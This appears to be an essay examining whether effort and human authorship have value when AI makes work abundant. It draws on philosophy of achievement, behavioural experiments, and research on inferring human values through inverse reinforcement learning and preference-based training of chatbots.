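In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that difficult activities are good as such. Building a successful business is an achievement and tying one's shoelaces usually isn't, and he thinks this is mainly because building a business is harder. He also appeals to Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which could give someone the full experience of climbing Everest while they lay still. Most people think a life on the machine would lack something, and Hurka thinks part of what it lacks is achievement, since people on the machine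 never realise any goal in the world.

Hurka offers a simple way to compare achievements. Each goal that a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit of value, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. But suppose four of the seven are means to two others, which are in turn means to the last:

**value = 7 for the final goal + (2 × 3) for the middle goals + (4 × 1) for the first steps = 17**

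Hurka says the numbers are artificial, but they help show what a person might give up by handing work to a machine. If she designs a boat, learns to cut and join the wood, and builds it, she has achieved a series of connected goals. If she asks a machine for a boat instead, the boat may be better, but she has achieved little more than getting it.

In her 2015 book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person must bring about competently, not by luck. Something is difficult for a person if it takes enough intense effort. She thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the will and the capacity to reason, so an achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless.

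The two accounts differ over a pianist who finds a complicated piece easy. On Hurka's account, playing it is a great achievement because it involves many connected goals and a lot of precision. On Bradford's, the achievement depends on how much effort it took, so a beginner struggling through a nursery tune may achieve more. She could count the pianist's years of practice as part of the process, but that doesn't solve the problem for a pianist who hardly needed to practise.

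Both views seem to imply that doing one's taxes in oven gloves is better than doing them with bare hands. Defenders of either view could accept this and add that the gain is tiny and the time has better uses. Hurka's model also assigns little value to repetitive steps, which excludes much pointless drudgery. He is less sure about weightlifting, where the need for brute strength makes a lift harder without making it more complex.

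### Choosing obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that makes sense without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there. The players accept these restrictions because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, because he would gladly use the machine.

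Hurka wrote in the New Statesman (2019) that a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. In *Games and the Good* he argues that such a choice adds value of its own, because the climber chooses the climb for its difficulty, which is the property that makes it good.

Others think Hurka puts too much weight on difficulty. In his part of the joint paper with Hurka, John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. Jonathan Gingerich, in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, points to the experience of freedom that comes from doing something unnecessary. In *Defending Games*, C. Thi Nguyen connects a game's value to the struggle against obstacles, but writes that the struggle can be worthwhile for its beauty or what it teaches as well as for the achievement. These views don't always conflict, since a hard game can also be playful and beautiful. But they matter for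 people who play badly and don't mind, because what those people do has little value on Hurka's account.

### Chess after the computers

The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and within about a decade no human could compete with the best programs. People still value chess, which suggests that an achievement need not lose its value when a machine can do better. Chess.com, the largest chess website, had more than 100 million registered members by the end of 2022, and matches between the best humans attract far more viewers than matches between the strongest programs.

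The number of members shows that people still want to play chess. It doesn't prove that computers did the game no harm, since chess also benefited from the internet, the pandemic and a hit television series about a chess player. Suits's definition helps explain why still wanting to play is reasonable. Nobody ever needed a checkmate for anything outside the game, so a program that can produce one faster is no more a substitute for playing than a helicopter is for climbing a mountain. Beating another person is also as hard as it was before 1997.

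The way chess sites treat cheats fits Dutton's view. A player who secretly follows a program's advice will probably play better than she could alone, but the sites ban people for it. As with Smith's recording, she has misrepresented what she did.

The Go player Lee Sedol is a counterexample of sorts. He lost four games out of five to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, and when he retired in 2019 he explained that even if he became the best player, there was something that couldn't be defeated. He could still have had difficult games against other people, but he could no longer play better than anyone or anything else in the world. His ambition to be the best was positional, so another player's improvement could put it out of reach even if his own play didn't get worse.

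Chess is an easy case because the result of a game has no other use. A translator or a doctor may want to do something difficult, but she also wants readers to have the book or patients to get well. If a machine would have done the job just as well, her effort is still impressive, but it no longer makes a difference to the readers or patients. Suits's farmer is in the same position once he can afford the harvester. If he keeps cutting wheat by hand because he likes the challenge, his work has become a game, and he may miss doing work that someone needed.

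### Purpose when nobody needs to make an effort

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case, a "solved world" in which advanced technology can do anything that people now do for the sake of a result. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. Under deep redundancy, many unpaid activities lose their point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain.

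Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities done for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain. Suits described a similar utopia, in which one character could get houses by telepathy but chooses carpentry because it takes more skill. But Suits worried that many people would not find life worth living if they thought they were only playing games. Climbers, for example, might find it hard to take reaching the summit seriously if they could call a helicopter at any moment.

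Other people can supply purposes that don't have this problem. If a bride wants a speech written by her oldest friend, no machine can provide it, because part of what she wants is for her friend to have written it. The friend's effort is necessary again, but only because the bride cares who wrote the speech. If caring about that is a mistake, the friend's purpose is based on a mistake too.

### Can these values be explained away?

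Debunking arguments challenge a belief or preference by looking at what caused it. The fact that people care about effort is poor evidence that effort is worth caring about if they would have cared either way. Three explanations of this kind seem plausible. People may be following old rules of thumb that no longer work. They may be persuading themselves that their own hardship was worthwhile. Or they may be competing for status, in which case even sincere values could be harmful, because one person's gain is another's loss.

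The first explanation gives a good reason to doubt that effort in other people's work is good for its own sake. The armour experiment and the hiring data from Freelancer.com suggest that people often use effort as evidence of quality or ability. Someone who can see that two chairs are equally good, and who doesn't care about the maker, has little reason to pay more for the one that took longer. If she does care about the maker, she might even prefer the chair that was easier for him to make.

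A person's own effort needs a different explanation, because she isn't using it to guess at the quality of something she can't see. The best-known evidence comes from *The IKEA Effect* (2012), in which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Ariely asked people to make things and then bid for them with real money. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered 78 cents for it on average, while others offered 48 cents for an identical box that came ready-made. In another experiment, people folded origami:

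| Who made the origami | Who was bidding | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner | The beginner who made it | 23 cents |
| A beginner | Someone else | 5 cents |
| An expert | Someone else | 27 cents |

The beginners also wrongly expected other people to value their work as highly as they did. This looks like rationalised hardship. In an older experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) similarly found that women who had gone through an embarrassing initiation rated a dull group discussion more highly than women who had an easier initiation.

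But in another experiment by Norton and his colleagues, people who had to stop before finishing a box offered 59 cents for it, compared with $1.46 from those who finished. A need to justify effort doesn't easily explain this gap, because those who stopped early had made an effort too. The result fits Bradford's view a little better, since she thinks an achievement needs a product as well as effort. However, an unfinished box is also less useful, which could also explain the lower offers.

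The debunking argument therefore succeeds against people who think their wobbly paper crane is nearly as good as an expert's. They are mistaken, and they should give up that opinion when they learn about the IKEA effect, but they can still be glad they made the crane. The argument doesn't refute Hurka and Bradford, who claim only that making the crane was worth something, not that the effort improved it.

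Some reasons for caring about provenance face the same kind of objection. Participants in Ellen Winner's research preferred a copy made by the artist to one made by an assistant, and she told Behavioral Scientist that this preference reflects "a mystical, magical belief". If people think that some essence of the artist has passed into the canvas, they are mistaken, and their preference should weaken once they realize this.

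A person can value an object for its history without believing anything magical about it. The daughter knows that her father knitted the scarf and that his hands left nothing special in the wool. To show that she is mistaken, a debunker would have to show that a thing's history can't matter in itself, which is what Moore and his critics disagree about. Explaining where her attachment came from doesn't settle that. Parents' love for their own children has an obvious evolutionary explanation, but few people conclude that a parent should accept an exact duplicate in exchange for a child. She also can't be justifying her own hardship, because her father did the knitting.

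Status explains more of people's attachment to famous names than of their attachment to family keepsakes. A Rembrandt can impress visitors and only a few people can own one, whereas keeping the scarf impresses nobody and deprives nobody of anything.

Exclusivity is the hardest of the three to defend. Imas and Madarász's experiments suggest that it is more than a rule of thumb about quality or a way of showing off. But the preference they describe requires another person's loss. In the earlier example, a print is worth $10 to Ann if Ben has one too and $13 if he must go without. Ann gains $3 from his exclusion, while Ben loses $16 of enjoyment. With one owner and one person shut out, the owner always gains less than the other loses, because the weight α is less than 1.

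With more owners, adding up everyone's satisfaction can favour shutting a buyer out, even if another copy would cost nothing to make. In the example of the seller who turns away the keenest of three buyers, the two who remain gain $5.40 each, or $10.80 together, and the third loses only $10. Some philosophers would say that this shows what is wrong with counting every kind of satisfaction. The economist John Harsanyi, who thought that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, excluded antisocial ones such as envy and malice. If Ann enjoys a print more because Ben can't have it, her enjoyment depends on his disappointment much as malice would, though it isn't quite malice, since she may wish him no harm.

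Competitive games don't necessarily show that exclusivity can be good, even though a gold medal means nothing if everyone gets one. Losing runners can also achieve something difficult, and the winner's achievement depends on their running well, not on their going without a medal. Rarity can also matter without exclusion. For example, a library with the only surviving copy of a medieval poem has a strong reason to protect it, but can still let anyone read it.

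## What can be inferred about human values from behaviour under scarcity?

To serve real people's values, an economist or an AI system has to infer them, whereas a philosopher can stipulate what an imaginary person cares about. The evidence comes mostly from choices people made when good work was scarce and took a lot of effort.

### Working back from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to score highly on a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer, usually a program, watches someone act, assumes that people tend to choose what they value, and infers the reward function that would best explain the behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares this method with economists' use of revealed preferences and notes that the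 method requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's values lead to her actions.

A common model allows for some mistakes:

**P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)**

P(choice) is the probability that the person picks a given option, and *value* is what that option is worth to her, which the observer is trying to learn. β measures how reliably she picks the better option, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates exp(β × value) for each option and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential function, exp, is positive even when a value is negative.

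Suppose two prints cost the same, but one is worth $10 to a buyer and the other $8. If β is 0, she picks at random. She chooses the $10 print 73% of the time if β is 0.5, 88% if it is 1 and 98% if it is 2. Doubling β and halving every value would leave these percentages unchanged, so choices alone don't determine the scale of the values. Prices help determine it because they show how much money a person will give up.

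### Three buyers who look alike

Imagine a market before AI in which quality and effort always went together. Each good work scored 10 for both, and each mediocre one scored 5 for both. To keep the example simple, only the first two terms of the earlier model count:

**payment = a × quality + b × effort**

A buyer pays 10 for a good work that scores 10 on both quality and effort, and 5 for a mediocre work that scores 5 on both. She may put a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on effort, but weights of 0.4 and 0.6 predict the same payments. Because quality and effort are equal in everything she has ever bought, any two weights that add up to 1 fit all her purchases.

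AI then produces a work with a quality of 10 and an effort of 0. She would pay 10 for it under the first pair of weights and 4 under the second.

No amount of data from the old market can separate the two predictions, so an observer who began by thinking the two pairs equally likely should still think so after a million purchases there. One well-chosen offer would be far more useful. If β is 1 and the AI work costs 7, a buyer with the first pair of weights buys it 95% of the time, and a buyer with the second pair 5% of the time. A single purchase would move the odds from even to about 20 to 1 in favour of the first pair.

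Quality and effort were never perfectly correlated, so real records contain some information about how much weight people gave to each, though sometimes very little. If the correlation is 0.99, an observer needs about 50 times as much data to estimate the weights as precisely as if quality and effort varied independently.

A third kind of buyer cares only about quality but can't judge it before she pays, so she uses effort as evidence of it. When she first sees an AI work, she assumes it is bad because it took no effort.

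| Buyer | Pays for a good work in the old market | Pays for the AI work at first | Pays once everyone knows AI work can be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values quality and can see it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Values quality (0.4) and effort (0.6), and can see both | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Values quality but can't see it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The third buyer has the same values as the first, but an observer who assumed that she could see quality would conclude from her first two payments that she cared only about effort. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a simpler case of this problem. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. An observer has to work out what people believe as well as what they want. The observer can tell that the third buyer doesn't care only about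 effort because her payment recovers once her beliefs change. Similarly, employers on Freelancer.com stopped paying for tailored proposals once these no longer showed which freelancers were capable.

### When the surroundings change

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this problem. They consider a person who makes a series of choices, each leading to various outcomes with certain probabilities. Even if she follows the exponential rule exactly and the observer knows her behaviour perfectly, many reward functions fit that behaviour. This is harmless while nothing changes, because all of these functions rank her possible courses of action in the same order.

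The guarantee no longer holds when the same actions start to have different results. Skalse and Abate show that, however small the change, some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour will disagree as much as possible about what is best in the new situation. For example, people who ordered a good picture used to get one that took work to make. A reward function could therefore give any score to good pictures that took no work and still fit people's orders.

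This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often a real system would settle on a badly wrong reward function. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which what an observer learns from one person does carry over to small changes. But AI has reduced the effort behind a good picture from days to almost nothing, which is a large change.

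### Values or mistakes?

Suppose a buyer can see that the AI work is as good as the others and still pays only 4 for it. She might value effort, or she might value only quality and be marking the work down out of habit, because effort was a useful guide to quality for most of her life. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine which explanation is right.

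They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her values into actions, including all her biases and errors. The observer sees only the result:

**planner(reward) = behaviour**

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes a line. Choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. The buyer who pays 10 for the old work and 4 for the AI work could therefore be any of these people:

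| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Quality (0.4) and effort (0.6) | She acts on her values |
| Quality only | She mistakenly marks down work that took no effort |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |
| The opposite of what her payments suggest | She consistently does what is worst for her |

Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each row can be extended to cover whatever she does next. This problem is worse than the one in the old market, where the observer could have learned a lot from a single AI work at the right price.

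The last two rows look silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists can't rule them out in the usual way, by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. The "fixed habit" explanation is about as short as possible, since it contains little besides the behaviour itself. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner, so the two are almost equally simple.

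A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really thought the chocolate was worth would have to include such details.

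It is a theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann have only informal arguments for their conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, because the simplicity of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Yet people infer each other's values every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible value or an obvious mistake, which they can't have got from observation alone.

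One such assumption might be that a preference is genuine if the person still has it after learning all the relevant facts. By that test, a daughter who keeps the scarf her father made values his work, while a shopper who loses interest in a chair's long history after inspecting its joints was only using that history as evidence of quality. Someone else might assume that caring about a stranger's labour is always a mistake, and no one could refute either assumption using sales figures.

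Evidence about how someone reaches a decision may help show what they value when the decision itself doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She has a strong hand and calls. She might want to win and think her cards are better than his, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate its chances of winning, but only if the observer understood what each part of the program meant. That is much harder with a human brain.

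Skalse and Abate have worked out which wrong assumptions about people's errors do the most damage under the exponential rule. An observer who gets β wrong still ranks the person's options correctly, but any other error in the rule can make the ranking wrong. Identifying only the best option requires only that the person pick it more often than any other. The effort heuristic could break even this weaker condition if it regularly leads people to choose the worse of two chairs because that chair took longer to make.

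### From known values to new situations

An AI system will also meet situations that nobody has faced. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to show it. He has also never watched Emmanuel Macron's cousin deal with scorpions, yet he is confident that the cousin feels the same. Music services can predict which unfamiliar songs someone will like from what other listeners enjoy, but this approach needs precedents.

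De Font-Reaulx argues that people can make such predictions because values depend on one another. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine will help, an observer can infer that she wants the vaccine. The inference also works in reverse, from her getting the vaccine to her wish to avoid flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value (here, its final value) plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. For a buyer who can't see quality, this becomes:

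**value of effort = final value of effort + (chance that laborious work is good − chance that quick work is good) × value of good work**

Suppose a good picture is worth 10 to someone and a bad one nothing. If 90% of laborious pictures are good and only 10% of quick ones are, effort is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, even if she puts no final value on it. If AI then makes 90% of quick pictures good too, effort is worth nothing to her. A system that had recorded why she wanted laborious pictures could predict this change, while one that had recorded only the value of 8 would keep recommending them. De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected such inferences because they represent people's values with utility functions, which rank outcomes without giving the reasons for the ranking.

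This is a good account of how to extend instrumental values, but the observer must already know which values are instrumental. A person who puts a final value of 8 on effort behaves exactly like this buyer until AI arrives, and the formula gives the opposite prediction for her. De Font-Reaulx would use other information about a person's values and beliefs to choose between such explanations. His argument also assumes that people adjust their instrumental values sensibly when the facts change, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means an observer can't establish this from behaviour alone.

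### Different evidence, different weights

In practice, a system would learn quite different weights depending on which records it had.

| Evidence | Apparent weight on human origin or effort | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of labelled works | Modest | Answers cost nothing, and some may be protests |
| Bids for stories and games | Close to zero | The goods were cheap, and experiments could miss a small penalty |
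| Choices between unlabelled works | None, and people sometimes prefer the AI work | People don't know who made what |
| Sales of stock images | Small | Every picture has the same price, and most buyers just need an illustration |
| Art auctions | Very large for famous artists | A few rich bidders set prices, and some hope to resell |

A system that treated all this as noisy evidence about a single set of weights would mistake the disagreement for carelessness, lower its estimate of β and settle on an average that might describe nobody. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by scoring each value separately and letting the weights vary between people. They tested their method on simulated decisions, including route choices in a road network based on Shanghai's.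 Correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn there too.

Which evidence to trust depends on what the system has to decide. A picture library choosing what to stock should look at sales. The most informative evidence of what people value for its own sake is probably what they pay when they can see the quality for themselves and know who made the work. They have to give up money, and because they can see the quality, they have little reason to judge it by the effort involved.

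But a payment reflects only the values that the purchase can serve, so payments in Abel and Johnson's experiment couldn't reflect any concern for writers' livelihoods. Payments also depend on wealth, so a poor woman's low bid for her grandmother's ring doesn't mean that she cares little about it. Ratings can reflect values like these, but they also include a good deal of talk that people don't have to back up with action.

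*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that combining different kinds of data may remove some of the ambiguity. Doing so requires a separate account of how each kind arises. If a person rates an AI story lower than a human one but offers just as much money to finish it, her rating may be a protest, or she may not prefer the human story enough to pay more for it.

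### What blind comparisons leave out

Companies train chatbots and image generators partly on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. One method trains a program to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to get high scores from it. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves.

In public tests of chatbots, the people choosing usually don't know which system produced which answer. On Chatbot Arena, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a request, gets answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". She learns the models' names only after voting. Researchers often hide the source of images in the same way. For *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400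 pairs of images without knowing which model had made which, and the researchers also concealed the left-right order.

This is a sensible way to compare quality, because voters can't favour a company they like. But it deliberately removes provenance. When both outputs come from AI, there is no difference in human effort either. Under the exponential rule, the chance of choosing A over B depends on this sum:

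**a × (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (effort of A − effort of B)**

If neither output took a person any effort, the second term is zero whatever *b* is. A million votes would fit a *b* of 0 and a *b* of 0.6 equally well, so these votes contain no information about whether people care about effort.

Adding human work to image comparisons doesn't necessarily show whether people care about an image's origin. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that earlier collections mainly compared AI pictures with each other, and introduces a collection of 1.17 million choices that also includes real photographs. But origin can affect people's choices only if they know or guess which pictures are photographs, and they often guess wrongly.

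Blind comparisons may still reward the appearance of effort. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) mentions that people comparing answers may prefer longer or more formal ones even when the content is no better. Writing a longer answer usually takes a person more work, but it takes a chatbot very little. A system could therefore learn to imitate the signs of effort from people who were never asked whether they wanted the effort itself.

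The omission matters most when somebody cares who did the work. If a man asks a chatbot for a condolence note, raters comparing two drafts blind will favour the more moving one. The widow might have preferred three clumsy sentences he wrote himself, but she doesn't compare the drafts. The chatbot may well have learned from its training text that people value personal letters, but training on blind comparisons doesn't reward it for suggesting that he write one.

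### Breaking the link between quality and effort

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation very like the old market. A robot arm could pick up either of two cubes, and the larger one was always preferred. During training, the larger cube was also always red. A program trained on these preferences predicted new ones correctly 98% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, hardly better than guessing.

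Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve this. Moya and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, a system generally gives some weight to a feature that merely accompanies quality, even with unlimited data. In their post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, they describe testing a neural network after reversing the correlations it had learned from. It chose correctly only about 25% of the time, and increasing its training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference.

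Observing a person in different surroundings does help an observer infer her values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in sufficiently different environments, provided she follows a version of the exponential rule. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small practical example. When people corrected a robot arm near a laptop and a cup, none of the programs could determine that the corrections concerned the laptop. One of them could after the laptop was moved away.

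The equivalent for art would be to sell equally good pictures that took a painter twenty hours, took the same painter one hour, or came from AI. The price gap between the first two groups would measure the value of effort, and the gap between the last two would mostly measure the value of human origin. Showing the pictures to some buyers and only describing them to others would reveal who was using effort as evidence of quality. Finding equally good pictures would be hard, unless the researchers used one picture and lied about its history.

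Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require people to make new choices. They add "ties" to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant way, with the winner picked at random. In one experiment, a small language model chose between hotels. The right choice depended on price and star rating, but irrelevant details such as the street number were correlated with quality in the training data. When the researchers reversed that correlation, the model chose correctly 64% of the time after ordinary training and 87% after training with ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing the ties carefully helps further. In a similar hotel test with 500 ties, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when the ties were carefully chosen and 75% when they were picked at random.

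Ties work well for street numbers because everyone agrees that street numbers don't make a hotel better. Whether effort makes a picture better is still in question. If a developer treats a painting and an equally skilful AI picture as tied, and picks the winners at random, the system will learn to ignore effort whether or not people care about it. To find out whether people care, the developer would have to let buyers compare such pairs and tell them who made each picture. If buyers chose each kind about half the time, treating the pairs as ties would be reasonable.

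### Asking people for their reasons

Hwang and colleagues also tried adding a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and training the program to explain the preference by the features the reason mentions. For programs trained on two tasks, this raised accuracy after the colour swap from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason, so an observer wouldn't have to question people about everything they buy.

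These results are encouraging but too optimistic, because a computer generated both the preferences and the reasons for them, and the reasons were always true. Real people can be wrong about why they prefer something. A shopper may sincerely say that she loves the hours a carpenter put into a table, then stop caring about the hours once she has inspected the joints and can judge the table's quality for herself.

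Reasons are most useful as hypotheses to test. If the shopper says she values the carpenter's hours for their own sake, she should still pay extra when she can see that a table made more quickly is just as good. Asking for reasons doesn't make blind votes a good test of whether people value effort, though. *DSArena* (2026), which tests AI systems on data analysis, collects voters' reasons along with their blind choices. The reasons can show what voters liked about a report, but voters can hardly cite the work behind it if they don't know who did it.

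### Acting before the answer is known

When the evidence fits two explanations, a system can keep both. If the first two buyers in the example are equally likely, the average prediction for the AI work is 7, which is wrong for both of them. It is more useful to keep 10 and 4 as separate possibilities and look for an easy way to find out which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann think that staying close to agnostic is sometimes wise, because a system with a wrong model of people's values can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. But their result means that a system can't stay agnostic about everything. It has to rule out the possibility that people want the opposite of whatever they choose, or it could never act.

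Until it is clear what someone values, mistakes that can't be undone deserve extra caution. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to clear out a cupboard that contains her late mother's letters. The assistant could scan them and throw away the paper. She would lose nothing if she cares only about the words, but a scan can't replace the sheets her mother wrote on if those matter to her. Suppose keeping the letters is as bad for her as losing $5, and losing them would be as bad as losing $600 if the paper matters. The assistant should then keep them unless the chance that the paper matters is below 1 in 120, though asking her would be better.

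Caution is less straightforward when waiting can also cause losses. A publisher that keeps hiring illustrators until it knows whether readers care about human-made covers will pay more in the meantime. If it stops, some of the illustrators may leave the trade, and the publisher may not be able to get them back. The size and permanence of each possible loss therefore matter more than which choice looks like doing nothing.

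Keeping some human work on sale also lets buyers show whether they prefer it. In the small niches of the stock image market where production shifted almost entirely to AI, buyers had little chance to show a preference for photographs. A system that learned only from those sales could estimate that there was no demand for them.

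## Which values should count if abundance changes them?

The buyers in the previous examples had fixed values, and the difficulty was finding out what those values were. But living with plentiful AI work may change what people value. Anyone trying to serve people, whether a government or an AI system, then has to choose between their current values and their later ones.

### Why a listener might stop caring who made the music

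Suppose that in 2026 a listener called Nadia plays only songs by people, and by 2030 she plays whatever her streaming service offers, much of it AI-made. Judging by her listening history, she has stopped caring who made the music, but her values may not have changed at all.

Perhaps human-made music has become more expensive. If it is worth an extra $3 a month to her, she will pay for it when it costs $2 more than AI music but not when it costs $5 more. Or perhaps she avoided AI songs because she expected them to be dull, then heard some good ones. In that case she only ever cared about quality. The remaining possibility is that in 2026 she knew how good AI songs were and still wanted a person to have written her music, but in 2030 she no longer wants that.

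| Why Nadia switched | What would bring her back? | What would she have played in 2026 if she had known how good AI songs were? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made music became more expensive | A lower price | Human songs |
| She learned that AI songs can be good | Better human songs | AI songs |
| She no longer values human origin | Neither a lower price nor the old belief about AI songs | Human songs |

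A change of belief can happen very quickly. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe, in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. Within 60 seconds of listening, people rated an AI song as highly as the same song labelled "human-made". Few people revise their values in a minute, so these listeners had probably underestimated how much they would like the song. But listeners who enjoyed AI music were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it. They may have cared about something besides the sound, or they may have been embarrassed.

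### What surveys and experiments show about change

There are no long-run data on how much people value human-made work. The longest series of surveys covers AI in general. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, according to Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even as the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half by February 2026, though Pew worded the question about use differently in the two years. Concern about AI doesn't show how much people value human-made work, because someone can worry about losing their job to AI without minding whether a person wrote a song.

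In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 Americans, 49% said they would like a painting less if they found out that AI had made it, and 48% said it wouldn't change their view (Pew Research Center, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said it wouldn't change their view. Among adults under 30, 66% said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over.

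De Rooij's meta-analysis found the reverse, with a larger label effect among older participants. The results may differ because the survey asked people to predict their reactions, while the experiments measured them. The age gap also doesn't show where opinion is heading. If today's young adults keep their views, dislike of AI art will become more common as they replace older people, but their views may soften with age.

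Repeated surveys about music cover only about a year, and they disagree. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Americans' net interest in music made with generative AI (the share more interested minus the share less interested) fell from −13 to −20 percentage points during 2025. The decline was especially notable among young people. The −20 figure matches the September results in Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), where 44% were less interested and 24% were more interested.

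Answers to the Deezer-Ipsos surveys changed less. In 2025, 73% wanted to know when a service recommended AI-generated tracks, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Content* (2025), and Wendel gives 72% for 2026. The share who wanted to filter out AI music fell slightly. Yet Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Deezer-Studie*, describes growing scepticism, and Wendel reports more fear that AI could make music less creative. People may have become more worried about AI music without becoming keener to avoid it.

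Label experiments go back to 2017, but nobody seems to have established whether the effect has grown or shrunk since then. Researchers used different works, labels and participants, so a smaller effect in a later study could have many causes. A better test would repeat one experiment every year with the same works, the same labels and preferably the same people.

The effect of familiarity with AI is also unclear. Futurism's *New poll Americans loathe AI* mentions a study in the *Journal of Marketing* in which the people most enthusiastic about AI tended to know the least about it. The study compared different people, who may also differ in other ways, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes someone like it less.

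Ionela Bara and her colleagues tested the effect of knowledge more directly, in three experiments with 100 people each. As she explains in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, participants in the first experiment saw 40 AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short explanation that the program had learned from a large collection of art images and descriptions, which could include artists' names. These participants found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone made money or gained prestige from them, but no less attractive. In the second experiment, hearing that some of the works had been exhibited, sold or praised didn't make informed participants more accepting. In the third, people who had received no such explanation quickly matched AI and human pictures with words like "good" and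 "bad", and showed no strong automatic bias either way.

Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The experiments don't quite show this, because they measured reactions to a paragraph, not changes over months or years. The readers also may not have acquired a new value. They may have always thought it wrong to profit from artists' work without paying them, and only come to believe that AI pictures involved this after reading the paragraph.

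### Present values, later values or both

If only prices or beliefs have changed, Nadia's earlier and later values don't conflict. It is harder to decide which should count if the values themselves have changed, because in 2026 she wants her future music to be made by people, and in 2030 she won't care who makes it.

One option is to count only her present values, since she is the one choosing. But people can be wrong about how they will feel once they get what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. An AI assistant that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

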